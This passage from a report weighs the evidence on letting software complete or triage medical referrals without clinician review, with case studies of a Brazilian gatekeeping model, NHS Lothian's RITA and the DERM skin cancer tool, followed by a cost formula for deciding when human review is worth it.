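The score also has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of decisions scored at 0.90 are right. Even a calibrated score can be high when the decision is based on a false entry in the letter, such as the "No" for weight loss.

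Clinicians receive the referrals that the software found unclear. These probably take longer than average to read, so automating 40% of referrals would save less than 40% of the reading time.

### A gatekeeping model in Brazil

In the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, a primary care doctor's referral goes first to a regulation centre, where gatekeepers compare it with a protocol and either authorise it or ask the doctor for more information. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* (Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that makes this first decision from the doctor's free text. The researchers developed it on 45,039 referrals to five specialties, using the gatekeepers' past decisions as the correct answers. The model had to run on public computers with limited capacity, so they chose a small neural network and did not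 test the kind of model behind current chatbots.

The researchers then tested the model on 1,750 referrals from the state capital, Porto Alegre. Two physicians on the team judged each referral independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The table compares the answers of the local gatekeepers and the model with those the two physicians agreed on.

| Compared with the experts | Gatekeepers | Model |
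|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share authorised, of referrals the experts would authorise | 89.7% | 54.2% |
| Specificity: share held back, of referrals the experts would query | 34.0% | 80.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that matched | 52.2% | 71.6% |
| Share of authorisations the experts agreed with | 39.7% | 56.8% |

The model was more accurate overall because it authorised far fewer referrals. These figures imply that the gatekeepers authorised about 74% and the model about 31%, while the experts would have authorised 33%. The gatekeepers may have been unusually lenient, since those at another centre, whose decisions trained the model, had authorised only 37%. The model's advantage might have been smaller against stricter gatekeepers. The experts agreed on only 79.8% of referrals before discussion, so some of the "errors" by both the gatekeepers and the model are matters of judgement.

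Vergara and colleagues suggest running the model first to authorise the referrals it can, and leaving the rest to gatekeepers. Its low sensitivity would then do little harm, because a person would read every referral it did not authorise. They estimate that the model could immediately authorise 22,000 of the state's 72,000 monthly referrals. The estimate assumes that the results for five specialties apply to all the others.

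The researchers also tested stricter thresholds. The shares and monthly numbers below are calculated from their sensitivity and specificity at each one.

| Threshold | Share authorised automatically | Referrals a month, of 72,000 | Share of these the experts would query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 22,400 | 43% |
| 60% | 23% | 16,300 | 39% |
| 70% | 15% | 11,000 | 32% |
| 80% | 8% | 6,000 | 24% |

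Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% reduces automation by almost three-quarters, and the experts would still query about one in four of the remaining authorisations. The model may also be slightly overconfident, since the experts agreed with only about 76% of the referrals automated at the 80% threshold, although all of them scored at least 0.8. This comparison is based on roughly 145 referrals, so the difference could be due to chance.

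The same threshold can also work very differently across specialties. At 80%, the experts would have queried roughly one of the 11 referrals the model authorised in proctology, but 12 of the 34 in endocrinology. These numbers are small, but a service should probably check the threshold in each specialty before using it for all of them.

Vergara and colleagues call their strategy conservative because a wrong authorisation leads to an unnecessary specialist visit instead of a delay in necessary care. This is mostly true for the patient whose referral the model authorises, but less so for the patients behind them in the queue, particularly in a state with long waiting lists. However, the experts' queries don't mean that all these visits were unnecessary, because some doctors would have supplied the missing information and obtained authorisation anyway.

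The same group has planned a randomised trial. According to MedPath's *Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, a copy of the trial's registration, the trial will randomly assign referrals to the algorithm or to human gatekeepers. It will exclude referrals that have attachments or on which the algorithm is less than 80% confident. Its main outcome is the share of referrals that receive a final decision within six months. The other listed outcomes cover waiting times, the size of the waiting list and the use of remote consultations, so the trial may show that the algorithm is faster without showing whether its decisions are right. BiotechHunter's *Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* lists the trial as not yet recruiting, with data collection for the main outcome due to finish in December 2028.

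Vergara and colleagues write that gatekeepers review most referrals, but according to the registration, nearly 70% are authorised automatically, often without clinical validation, because the state has too few gatekeepers. If the registration is right, the alternative to the model for many patients is authorisation without anyone reading the referral, so even a moderately accurate model could be an improvement.

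### NHS Lothian's triage system

NHS Lothian's system, RITA, assigns an urgency and a next step to gastroenterology referrals. NHS England describes it in an undated case study that lists a Deloitte manager as one of its two contacts. NHS Lothian and Deloitte trained the system on 12,000 past referrals. It reads the GP's letter and predicts an outcome such as "Urgent – Endoscopy Test". If the referral meets the automation criteria, RITA completes the triage in the hospital's administration system and triggers the next step, such as sending the referral to the booking team. A separate assistant on the clinician's desktop helps with other tasks, such as writing back to the GP with advice. Staff have used it for 10% to 30% of referrals.

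The health board introduced automatic triage in stages. In January 2019 it began a parallel run, in which RITA made predictions while clinicians triaged the same referrals as usual, so the team could compare the two without exposing patients to the software's mistakes. In January 2020 it began a live trial on two low-risk groups of patients. RITA triaged referrals first, and clinicians reviewed every automated referral afterwards. Because clinicians still had to read each one, Deloitte's estimate of about four minutes saved per referral can't apply to this stage.

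As with the Dublin test of Bloom, agreement with clinicians doesn't prove that a decision is right. Lothian's clinicians varied in their decisions, so RITA could disagree with one consultant but match what another would have done. RITA also learned from past decisions with the same variation. A panel of consultants judging a sample of referrals, as in the Brazilian study, would have given a better standard.

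NHS England reports that RITA has automatically triaged 40% to 50% of urgent suspected cancer referrals since January 2020. This percentage excludes other gastroenterology referrals. The trial was on low-risk groups, even though the figure is for suspected cancer. "Low-risk" might describe the triage decision rather than the disease, since a patient already on the urgent route may only need the right test. The case study doesn't define the two groups.

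It also gives no error rate, only the statement that performance on the automated cases was in line with the clinicians'. Clinicians reviewed every automated referral in the live trial, so they could have counted how many decisions they reversed and how many of those reversals mattered. Without that count, another hospital can't judge how risky it was to automate 40% to 50% of referrals.

The suppliers' own figures don't show how accurate the automated decisions were. Deloitte's *The surprising link between retail and healthcare* puts the training set at 20,000 letters, not 12,000, and claims "up to 80-90% accuracy" for suspected cancer. If that figure described the automated cases, at least one decision in ten would have been wrong, but it may cover all suspected cancer referrals, including those that RITA left to clinicians. NICE (2024), a software company unrelated to the English health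 institute of the same name, claims that its automation products halved triage time in Lothian and cut unnecessary appointments by 27%. The company lists one product for attended automation and one for unattended automation, like the two parts of RITA, so it probably supplied the software that carries out RITA's decisions.

No independent evaluation of RITA appears to be public. Contracts Finder (2021), the UK government's register of contracts, lists a £1 million contract for a "research and evaluation project" on RITA from November 2020 to September 2021, but the attached contract carries Deloitte's name. The system's current status is unclear. NHS England's *Using AI to improve back office efficiency in the NHS* describes the Edinburgh work as a two-year trial from January 2020, with funding for tests in other specialties. Its example is an invented patient whose consultant looks at the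 software's urgency rating before acting. Used this way, the software would only make a suggestion to a clinician, which is much less ambitious than automatic triage.

### A Canadian tool that writes the referral

RITA and the Brazilian model sort referrals that a clinician has already written. A Canadian tool for urgent eye problems also creates the referral. In *Using AI to Improve Ophthalmology Triage*, Shaw summarises a 2023 study of the tool by Tanya and colleagues. The tool follows a decision tree built from guidelines and expert opinion. It collects information about the patient's symptoms, works out a provisional diagnosis and urgency level, and sends an electronic referral to one of two community eye clinics. The referring clinician can also contact the on-call ophthalmologist directly.

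Between November 2020 and December 2021, the tool processed 96 referrals covering 59 diagnoses. The researchers compared its output with the ophthalmologist's conclusions after a full examination.

| Urgency on the tool's referral | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the ophthalmologist's | 66 | 68.8% |
| Too low | 15 | 15.6% |
| Too high | 8 | 8.3% |
| Not specified | 7 | 7.3% |

The tool did as well as the referring clinicians at choosing the disease category and better at naming the diagnosis. Shaw gives no percentage for the diagnoses and no figure for the referrers' own judgements of urgency, so it is hard to say whether 68.8% improves on ordinary referrals.

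The 15 cases where the tool rated urgency too low matter most, since some eye conditions can blind a patient within days. With only 96 referrals, the true share rated too low could plausibly be between 10% and 24%. The tool used seven levels of urgency, and a mistake of three levels would be harmful even if a mistake of one level may not be.

The seven referrals with no urgency rating are easier to handle, because a service could automatically send a clinician any case where the decision tree lacked the information to give an answer. The 15 referrals that the tool rated too low had no comparable marker. A clinic that wanted to automate only the safer referrals would need another criterion, such as excluding symptoms whose urgency the tool had often underestimated.

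### Diabetic eye screening

Software that reads photographs of the eye has a narrower task. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina (*diabetic retinopathy*), and early treatment can prevent loss of sight. At a screening visit, a staff member photographs the back of each eye. The software checks whether the image is clear enough to grade. If it is, the software looks for disease at or above a set severity and issues a result such as "refer" or "do not refer". In an autonomous service, no clinician reads the image before the patient receives the result. An eye specialist becomes involved only when a referred patient attends the appointment.

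By Jia and colleagues' criterion, this task suits delegation because it depends little on context. Screening software also produces a result while the patient is still in the building, an advantage in speed that a letter-reading system doesn't have.

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies of whether patients attended after referral. Patients referred through AI screening were 1.89 times as likely to attend as those referred in other ways (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), an increase of about 24 percentage points. The researchers rate this evidence as low-certainty because the results varied widely.

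| Study | How the comparison group was referred | Attended, AI | Attended, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people, randomised | Everyone with diabetes, without screening | 64.0% | 21.7% |
| US, adults | Everyone with diabetes, without screening | 55.4% | 18.7% |
| US, university eye institute | After remote human grading | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| China | After human grading | 77.8% | 58.4% |
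| Thailand | After grading by nurses | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% |
| Rwanda, randomised | AI result, given after human grading | 51.5% | 39.6% |

(Leigh and colleagues give both figures for the Thai comparison group.)

The largest differences come from clinics that had previously referred everyone. In the US trial of young people, 16 of the 25 patients referred by the software attended, compared with 18 of the 83 in the other group. Almost the same number attended in each group, so the software raised the percentage mainly by not referring people in whom it found no disease, and perhaps also because patients take a referral more seriously when they know a test was positive. Several of the other studies added reminders, scheduling calls or advice, which probably account for some of the increase.

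The Rwandan trial is the most informative about removing prior review. Software assessed every participant, and the researchers randomly assigned those with disease to receive the result immediately or three to five days later, after a person had graded the images. Attendance was 12 percentage points higher in the immediate group, a difference that was only just statistically significant (*P* = .048). That group also received a colour-coded report in person, while the others got a text message and a phone call, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Still, the trial suggests that holding a result for human review can reduce attendance.

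Leigh and colleagues translate the overall result into one extra completed referral for every four patients screened. Their percentages are based only on patients who were referred, so the figure should be one for every four patients *referred*, which is a much smaller benefit for the programme as a whole.

Poor photographs are a practical obstacle. The software could not grade 58.3% of images in the Thai study, and 35.0% and 29.4% in two of the American ones. All three studies treated an ungradable image as a reason to refer. This avoids reassuring people whose eyes the software couldn't assess, but it may send many people to the eye clinic only because their photograph was blurred. A programme could retake the photograph or pass it to a human grader before referring the patient.

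Attendance figures also leave out missed referrals, which here are the patients with disease whom the software wrongly cleared.

### DERM and the second human read

DERM, a skin cancer tool made by the British company Skin Analytics, has the best evidence on use with and without human review. It removes patients from a queue rather than adding them, after a GP has urgently referred them for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of these patients are confirmed to have cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an assessment by England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). A wrong discharge by DERM can delay a cancer diagnosis, whereas a wrong decision by the Brazilian model usually wastes an appointment.

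A trained member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM assigns the lesion to one of several types, using the most serious if it shows features of more than one. If DERM labels it as cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case. If DERM labels it benign in autonomous use, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with the result and advice on what changes to watch for. With a *second read*, a clinician looks at the images of benign-labelled lesions first and can overturn the discharge.

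NICE reports that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, a second read could raise this to about 98%. If 600 of 10,000 patients (6%) had cancer, DERM alone would miss 30 and DERM with a second read would miss 12, so the second readers would catch 18 of the 30 (60%). If DERM discharged half of the patients, the second readers would review about 5,000 cases, or roughly 280 for each cancer they found.

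The readers would also send back many people without cancer. In a study at two NHS trusts that NICE considered, readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, 2,000 to 2,500 patients in the example would return to the dermatologists' queue, and 18 of them would have cancer. The second read would find more than half of the missed cancers but cancel almost half of the reduction in workload. Overturning some discharges may have helped patients in other ways, for instance by identifying a skin condition that needed treatment.

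The 98% figure, from an Edge Health report on AI in the NHS, is less well supported than the 95%. The York University team that reviewed the evidence for NICE concluded that it could not assess the accuracy of DERM combined with a dermatologist. In the published version of their review, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (2026), Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues pooled the company's data on DERM alone and found that it detected 96.1% of malignant lesions. They estimate that about half of patients would avoid seeing a dermatologist, while around 1%, or 100 in 10,000, would go home with a malignant lesion. This is many more than the 30 in the example, perhaps because cancer was more common in the studies than in the national figures. Most of these lesions would be basal cell carcinomas, which usually grow slowly and rarely spread.

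Dermatologists also miss cancers. In one study, DERM detected 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists looking at images detected 97.0%. In another, DERM detected 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patient detected 93.8%. Neither difference was clear, and neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. In the second study, DERM correctly ruled out cancer in 45.0% of the lesions without it, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. So DERM may catch about as many cancers as a dermatologist but, based on the second study, it sends more non-cancerous lesions for further assessment.

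### The claim of no missed cancers

Skin Analytics has argued for removing the second read. Its researchers reported that, of 1,783 patients whom a newer version of DERM marked for discharge at two hospital trusts, none had a skin cancer. They concluded that this was enough evidence to drop the second read for low-risk lesions.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, dispute this. DERM assessed only 10,925 of the 14,500 cases, and the company's researchers gave no breakdown of the other 24.7%. If those were the more ambiguous lesions, the results would look better than they should.

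They also question the number of cancers recorded. When the trusts changed from the older version of DERM to the newer one, the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software can't halve the number of cancers in a population. Had the earlier rates continued, the two trusts would have recorded about 460 more cancers in the later period. Anderson and colleagues suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the company analysed the data. DERM may have flagged most of those patients correctly, but nobody could confirm that it had missed no cancers until their results arrived. One of the three critics has received fees from another company in the field.

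The argument also applies to patients whom both DERM and the second reader discharged. Few of them would have had a biopsy, so a cancer that both missed might be found only if the patient returned.

### Which patients DERM can assess

About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway don't qualify for DERM, including those under nails, on palms or soles, or hidden by hair. Patients with these lesions go to a dermatologist instead, so the exclusions act as criteria for automation. Walton and colleagues warn that the exclusions probably raise DERM's measured accuracy. That may be acceptable if a clinic applies the same exclusions as the studies did, but a clinic that photographs a lesion hidden by hair anyway can't rely on the published figures.

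There is very little evidence on DERM's accuracy for people with black or brown skin. One study included 94 lesions with a final diagnosis from people with the two darkest skin types, but only one was a basal cell carcinoma and two were pre-cancerous. DERM flagged all three. An overall accuracy figure based mainly on white patients can't make up for so few cases, so NICE recommends that a health professional review the results for people with black or brown skin. Skin Analytics can automatically route patients with the darkest skin types to a clinician, however confident DERM is in the individual case, because there is so little evidence about this group.

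The studies tested older versions of DERM than the one the NHS was using when Walton and colleagues did their review, and the newer version had different threshold settings for sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy also varied with the phone model. A hospital that buys DERM now would need its own figures to know how the current settings balance missed cancers against unnecessary appointments.

### NICE's decision and the move to autonomous use

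In its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), NICE called for more research before the NHS used DERM. Its final guidance of May 2025 allows use for three years while the company gathers evidence, provided services manage the risk of missed cancers. NICE recommends review for people with black or brown skin, regular monitoring and, where necessary, further safeguards such as a second read for other patients. It reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

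NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It also recommends asking patients for informed consent. It estimates that DERM will discharge around 30% of cases, compared with Walton and colleagues' estimate of half.

The advice gives neither a maximum acceptable number of missed cancers nor the number of cases a hospital should double-check before it stops checking. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, which lists 25 NHS partners, interprets confidence as staff becoming comfortable taking good photographs and applying the exclusions. Those skills matter, but a team could master both without learning how many cancers its second readers had caught.

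The company estimates that dropping the second read would save the equivalent of about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 per 10,000 urgent referrals. However, an evaluation summarised by NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership in south-east England, estimates that with the second read DERM returns £1.10 for every £1 spent, and that this could fall to £1.00 without it. The evaluators had limited data on the effects of missed cancers, so neither estimate is enough to decide whether the second read is worth keeping.

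Staff and patients seem more willing to accept DERM when a clinician checks its output than when it works alone. Walton and colleagues found very substantial resistance, particularly among clinicians, to discharging patients without any assessment by a dermatologist. Clinicians interviewed at four NHS trusts were more open to removing the check eventually, if the data supported it. The lay members of NICE's committee worried that patients discharged by software alone might not trust the result and would go back to their GP. If many did, the work saved at the hospital would shift to GPs.

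Removing the second read also removes one way of finding DERM's mistakes. While a clinician checks the discharges, the hospital finds some mistakes within days. Without that check, it would have to look for discharged patients who were later diagnosed with cancer, and some of those diagnoses could take months or years.

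## Calculating when review is worth its cost

Dropping the second read on DERM would save clinician time, but more cancers would be missed. Any service that considers removing a clinician's check faces a similar trade-off, and a short formula shows what information the service needs to decide.

### The break-even rule

If *p* is the probability that a referral completed by software contains a consequential error, and *H* is the average harm from such an error, then sending the referral unread has an expected harm of *p* × *H*. A clinician who reviews it first will catch an error with probability *d*, the catch rate, which reduces the expected harm to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. Review therefore prevents an expected harm of *p* × *d* × *H*.

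The review takes *t* minutes, each worth *v*, and waiting for it does the patient an average harm of *D*. Review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *t* × *v* + *D*

All the terms need the same unit, such as pounds. If reviewers also introduce errors, these should be subtracted from the errors caught when calculating *d*.

A service that doesn't know *H* can rearrange the rule to find how harmful an error must be for review to be worthwhile. Lijo (2026) does this for AI tools in general in *Counting the Bandages*, using minutes instead of money. His "break-even defect cost" is the time a tool saves per task divided by the number of extra errors it lets through per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. People may find it easier to agree on whether an error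 takes more or less than ten hours to fix than on an exact figure.

### Estimating the terms

A service can measure three of the terms itself: *p* by checking a sample of referrals against patients' records, *d* by planting test errors, and *t* by timing reviewers. Published figures for *d* and *t* are mostly for documents other than referrals.

English services can use standard costs for *v*. *Unit Costs of Health and Social Care 2024 Manual* (Jones, Weatherly and colleagues, 2025) gives the cost of an hour of a GP's work in 2023/24 as £118 to £161, depending on whether the figure includes the GP's training and the practice's other care staff. That is roughly £2.00 to £2.70 a minute. The manual also gives £3.27 to £4.47 per minute of patient contact, but this figure spreads the cost of a GP's other work over the time spent with patients, so using it for paperwork would count some of the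 cost twice.

A GP's time may be worth more than the practice pays for it. If the practice has no spare appointments, an hour of review displaces an hour of consultations, so the value of that hour is whatever patients would have gained from those consultations.

*H* is harder to estimate because most errors, even consequential ones, won't harm the patient much. Suppose the wrong "No" for weight loss moves patients like our 62-year-old from the urgent queue to the routine one. One in ten of them has cancer, and each of those loses the equivalent of half a year in full health because of the delay. The average loss is then 0.05 of a *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which NICE describes as a measure combining length and quality of life. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY when it appraises new treatments. At £30,000 per QALY, *H* would be £1,500.

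Everything in that example except NICE's range is invented. The threshold is meant for deciding which treatments are good value, and a service might reasonably put a higher price on harm that it causes.

*D* depends on the patient and on the queue. A day's wait for review may do no harm to a routine patient who would wait three months anyway, provided he keeps his place. It could matter more to someone with suspected cancer, although *H* is probably higher for him too. Delay can also reduce attendance, as the Rwandan trial of eye screening suggests. When reviewers are busy, each new form increases *D*. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies software that passes cases to overloaded experts, and it therefore makes the penalty for passing on another case depend on how many are already waiting.

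Nobody seems to have measured *H* or *D* for referrals that software completed, so a service would have to try a range of values and see whether its decision changes.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Software completes 10,000 referrals, and 200 of them (2%) contain a consequential error. A clinician takes 4.5 minutes to review each referral, or 750 hours for all of them. At £133 an hour, which is within the range for a GP, each review costs about £10. The example assumes that delay does no harm, so *D* is zero.

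The software can also sort the referrals by risk. Errors occur in 0.5% of the safer half (25 referrals) and 3.5% of the riskier half (175 referrals). The table shows what review achieves at catch rates of one third and 90%.

| Referrals reviewed | Hours | Errors caught at one third | Cost per error caught | Errors caught at 90% | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 750 | 67 | £1,500 | 180 | £560 |
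| Riskier 5,000 | 375 | 58 | £860 | 157–158 | £320 |
| Safer 5,000 | 375 | 8 | £6,000 | 22–23 | £2,200 |

Full review takes about 11 hours per error caught at the lower catch rate and about 4 hours at the higher one. If *H* is £1,500, full review only just breaks even on average at the lower rate. Reviewing the riskier half of referrals is clearly worthwhile, but reviewing the safer half costs four times as much as the harm it prevents.

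The service could therefore send the safer half automatically and review the rest, which would cut review time to 375 hours. Compared with full review, about 8 more errors would get through at the lower catch rate, and 22 to 23 more at the higher one. With *H* at £1,500, the saving would justify the extra errors at either catch rate, but if *H* were £10,000, it would not justify them at either.

The service could also keep all 750 hours and spend nine minutes on each of the riskier referrals. To match the 67 errors that full review catches at the lower rate, reviewers would need to catch 38% of the errors in that half instead of 33%. Lijo uses a simple model in which each extra minute finds the same share of the remaining errors. Under that model, doubling the time would raise the catch rate from 33% to 56%, or 97 errors. The real gain may be smaller, because a GP who doesn't know that a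 hospital letter exists won't find the medicine change in it by spending longer on the form.

If reviewers already catch 90% of errors, reviewing only the riskier half can't match full review. Even perfect reviewers would find only 175 errors in that half, compared with 180 under full review.

A service with limited reviewing time can apply this approach to single referrals instead of halves. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental AI, shows that reviewing the cases with the largest expected saving first minimises cost. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before. The largest saving doesn't always come from the referral most likely to be wrong, since review achieves little if the clinician is unlikely to notice the error. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) recommends estimating both the software's and the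 human's chance of error on each case. Its analysis of diabetic eye disease found that using these estimates to divide cases between them could improve performance.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment that also supports dividing the cases. The best policy automated cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones. When people saw a confident prediction, they put in less effort, but they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the older model they had tested, people would still handle a substantial share of cases, but the combined system would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. The participants weren't clinicians and the experiment counted every wrong answer equally, so the result may not carry over to referrals.

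### When more cases make reviewers worse

In the worked example, clinicians catch the same share of errors however many referrals they read. Suppose instead that they catch half of the errors when they review only the riskier 5,000 referrals, but 40% when they review all 10,000. Reviewing all of them would then take 375 more hours and catch fewer errors, 80 rather than 87 or 88.

The best number of cases to send therefore depends on how quickly reviewers get worse as their caseload grows. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, show how to find it. In their model, software examines a batch of cases, decides some itself and passes the rest to a person, who decides without seeing the software's answer. They call each case passed to the person a "referral", which is unrelated to referring a patient.

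Each case has a *referral index*, the expected cost if the software decides minus the expected cost if the person decides. The person's expected cost includes the cost of passing the case on, and it depends on how many cases she handles. The software tries each possible workload. For a workload of six, it picks the six cases with the highest indexes and adds up those indexes. For seven, it recalculates every index, because the person is slightly less accurate with the extra case, and adds up the top seven. It then chooses the workload with the highest total.

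Kaza and colleagues tested the method on a radar simulator, not in a clinical study. Participants had two minutes to label objects as hostile or not by following a decision tree. One group of 18 people provided the error rates for workloads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. A second group of 14 then worked under two policies, one that used the referral index and one that gave them seven randomly chosen objects each round. Penalties for mistakes were lower under the index policy, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

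The experiment is better evidence for choosing the right cases than for adjusting the workload, because both policies used the measured decline to set how many objects to send, but only the index policy selected them based on the objects themselves. A fairer test of the workload adjustment would compare the index policy with one that also chose cases by risk but did not account for the decline in people's performance.

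Much of the measured decline also seems to have come from people running out of time. A simple model in which participants finished ten objects and the system labelled the rest at random matched the results fairly well. A GP practice that ran out of time would be more likely to leave forms waiting, which would increase *D* instead of reducing *d*. But GPs who hurried to clear the queue might miss more errors. The researchers discarded data from the ten of the first group's original 28 people who completed less than 55% of their tasks, so the decline may be steeper than measured.

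Kaza and colleagues let participants rest between rounds. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models tiredness that builds up over a session, but it tests the method on simulated workers whose accuracy rises briefly and then falls. The mix of cases may matter as well as the number. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found in a user study that people were less accurate on whichever type of case made up most of their work. A service that automates its safer referrals should therefore measure the catch rate again afterwards, because its reviewers will see a different mix.

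### Costs that fall on different people

The rule adds together the expense of review and the harm from errors, which fall on different people. The GP practice pays for review, the patient suffers from an error, and the hospital may have to correct it. Lijo points out that an error that gets through often affects someone other than the worker. A practice that counted only the effects on itself would probably review too little.

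A favourable total can also hide a group of patients who do badly. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 patients have most of their history in scanned letters, and that 10% of their referrals contain an error. They would account for 50 of the 200 errors, or a quarter, although they are only 5% of the patients. Sending everything automatically might still save money overall, but most of the benefit would go to others. Listing the costs separately for the practice, the hospital and each group of patients would show this, as would calculating the rule for the 500 alone.

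### Rare, severe errors

An average value of *H* can depend on a single case. Suppose 199 of the 200 errors each do £500 of harm and the other does £200,000. The average is still about £1,500, but that one error accounts for two-thirds of the total harm. An audit of 50 of these errors has a one-in-four chance of including it. If the audit misses it, the estimate of *H* is £500, and full review appears not to be worth its cost at the lower catch rate. If the audit includes it, the estimate is about £4,500, and full review appears to be well worth its cost.

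The catch rate for severe errors then matters far more than the average catch rate. If reviewers caught a third of the ordinary errors but never the severe one, they would prevent about £33,000 of harm, not the £100,000 calculated from the averages. A service can avoid this mistake by calculating *p* × *d* × *H* for each kind of error and adding the results.

In the earlier example of 10,000 urgent referrals, second readers found 18 cancers that DERM had missed. Skin Analytics estimates that dropping the second read would save £60,000, which comes to about £3,300 per cancer found. At £30,000 per year of full health, that would pay for roughly 40 days. Finding a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma a few months earlier might be worth less than that, but finding a melanoma could be worth many times more, so the decision could depend on how many of the 18 were melanomas. The £3,300 is uncertain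 because the two figures come from different sources and the company's estimate may not include all the appointments that second readers create.

Some errors may be too serious to accept in exchange for saved time. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes separate limits on errors in critical fields, so that good results elsewhere can't offset them. The paper is theoretical and concerns documents such as invoices, but the idea would suit referrals. A service could refuse to automate a type of referral if the software misread red flags too often, even if automation was better on average.

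### Unreliable estimates of risk

Dividing referrals into safer and riskier halves works only if the software's estimates of *p* are roughly right. In the worked example, suppose the true error rate in the "safer" half is 1.5% instead of 0.5%. Automatic sending would then let through 75 errors from that half instead of 25. With a 90% catch rate, reviewing those referrals would cost about £740 per error caught, down from £2,200. If *H* is £1,500, review would be worth its cost.

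The mathematical arguments for selective review usually assume that the AI's scores are accurate probabilities. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives a rule that automates decisions for patients with very low or very high scores and sends those in the middle to a clinician. Its proof requires calibrated scores and clinicians who never make mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* allows for reviewers' mistakes, but its rule also needs accurate probabilities.

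Overestimating the software's accuracy may do more damage than underestimating it. In one of Lijo's calculations, a worker needs an average of five minutes to find an error. If she believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, she saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less, but the harm from the errors she misses turns that saving into a net loss equivalent to 33.5 minutes. If she believes they are ten times more common, she wastes only 7 minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model reviewed short financial briefs written by AI. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Clinicians might respond differently from an AI reviewer.

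Review also produces evidence about *p*, which the rule leaves out, so a service that is unsure of *p* should start with more review than the rule recommends. Finding no errors in a small sample is not enough reason to stop reviewing. By Lijo's calculation, it takes 352 clean checks in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

### Patients further back in the queue

An unnecessary referral may do little harm to the patient who receives it but more to others, so a service that considers only that patient can underestimate *H*. Suppose software wrongly marks a referral as urgent and the patient goes ahead of 1,000 people at a clinic that sees 100 a week. Each of them waits one appointment longer, which is a hundredth of a week. Together they wait an extra ten weeks, and the reason isn't in any of their records.

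One unnecessary referral makes little difference to each person behind it in the queue, but software can produce many. At its lowest threshold, the Brazilian gatekeeping model would authorise about 9,600 referrals a month that experts would query. Any of these that were unnecessary would lengthen the queue.

The harm also depends on how full the clinic is. An unnecessary visit does other patients almost no harm if the appointment would have gone unused. A GP practice that wants to estimate *H* for unnecessary referrals needs to know how long the receiving clinic's waiting list is, and should recalculate when the list grows.

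## Rules on when a clinician must approve

Even if a service decides that automatic sending is worth the risks, any of three sets of rules may prohibit it. The NHS controls what software may do on its referral system, device regulators control what suppliers may sell, and data protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement.

### Unattended action in the e-Referral Service

Software with unattended access to e-RS may write only triage outcomes, so creating a referral still requires a logged-in health worker. The NHS permits these outcomes for referrals that are awaiting review in a triage service or that went to the hospital's worklist because the clinic had no free slots.

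Before a hospital can record outcomes this way, its Chief Information Officer and its Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for keeping patients' information confidential, must agree to the automated process. The hospital also names a senior responsible person, usually a manager, who is accountable for all the automated actions. This person needs a current profile on the NHS's national systems. If the profile lapses, the connection fails, so the NHS wants four weeks' notice before the person leaves.

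An NHS panel reviews each proposed use, which can take 20 working days. The hospital must also:

- document each automated workflow with a diagram
- have clinicians approve the referral criteria
- check with connected organisations for risks further along the pathway
- assess the clinical risks under DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that deploy health software
- monitor the process continuously and have a procedure for failures.

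Clinicians therefore approve the criteria in advance, and nobody has to approve the individual patient.

### Where fixed criteria end

The NHS's rule that the automated process "must not include clinical decision making" is hard to reconcile with letting software record triage outcomes. NHS Digital's documentation for an older version of the function defined a review outcome as a clinical assessment of the patient's needs that lets the service accept or reject the referral. The most likely explanation is that clinicians make the clinical decision for a whole group of patients when they approve the criteria, and the software only applies it.

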